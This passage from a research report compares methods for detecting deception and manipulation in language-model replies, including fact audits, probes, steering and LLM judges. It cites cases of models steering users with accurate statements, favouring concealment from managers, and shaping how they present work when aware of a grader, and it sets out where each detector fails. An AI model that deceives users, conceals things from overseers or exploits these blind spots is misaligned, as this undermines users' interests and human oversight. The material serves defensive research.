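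The test did include some information about intent, because many of the scenarios stated the deceptive goal outright. In one, DECOR listed the user's wish to create "the illusion of a steep discount" as a decisive fact. The scores may therefore partly reflect whether a reply went along with a goal stated in the prompt. On 47 multi-turn conversations, DECOR's AUROC was only 0.654, though the alternatives did worse.

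One of DECOR's failures closely resembles the boot shop case. A salesperson on commission recommended Product A to a customer with sensitive skin, while admitting that only Product B was specially formulated for sensitivity. The experts labelled the reply deceptive because it still steered the customer towards the less suitable product. DECOR gave every fact a score of 0 on every dimension. The salesperson had disclosed the relevant fact, and comparing facts does not measure how the reply steered the customer.

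A fact audit is still a good way to find misleading omissions when the auditor has the source material, and she can use its results to choose which replies to examine with the tests for intent.

### The tools side by side

The table compares the main tools. The last row is Ward and colleagues' test of intent, which examines the aim most directly but is not an attribution method.

| Tool | Question it addresses | Access needed | Best evidence | Main failure |
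|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input attribution, such as LIME and SHAP | Which parts of the prompt made this wording more likely? | The full prompt and repeated runs; some methods need gradients or attention weights | TracLLM and AttnTrace found planted instructions with a precision of 0.94–0.99 | Assistants with different aims can have identical scores |
| Influence functions | Which training examples contributed to the behaviour? | Training data and model parameters | Rewriting the answers in selected examples changed behaviour more than rewriting random ones | Deleting the top-ranked examples often works no better than deleting random ones |
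| Probes | Do the activations carry a particular property, such as falsehood? | Activations and labelled examples | Hollinsworth and colleagues separated honest and lying versions of the same denial | A probe may detect a role or obedience, and a lie probe can miss misleading truths |
| Internal features and steering | Which concepts are active, and does changing them change the wording? | Activations and the ability to alter them | Steering Claude away from representing a grader changed how it presented its work | A feature can be active when a model only recognises manipulation |
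| Resampling and attribution patching | Where does the reasoning turn towards deception, and which parts of the model contribute? | Written reasoning; patching also needs the model's internals | Merrill and Srivastava reduced deceptive endings from 63.0% to 51.9% by steering | The labels record actions and not reasons |
| Language-model judges | Does the reply look manipulative? | The prompt and reply | GPT-4.1 missed 12% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% when Srivastav and colleagues named the category | False alarms outnumber real cases when manipulation is rare |
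| Fact audits | Which facts did the reply omit, distort or obscure? | Source facts and the reply | DECOR's AUROC was 0.935 on single replies | Cai and colleagues report a missed case of steering with accurate statements |
| Settling the outcome | Would the model choose this wording if it could not affect the outcome? | The ability to edit the prompt and rerun the model | In Shkolnikov's related test, models favoured concealment more when the manager did not already know the truth | The result can depend heavily on how the auditor words the prompt |
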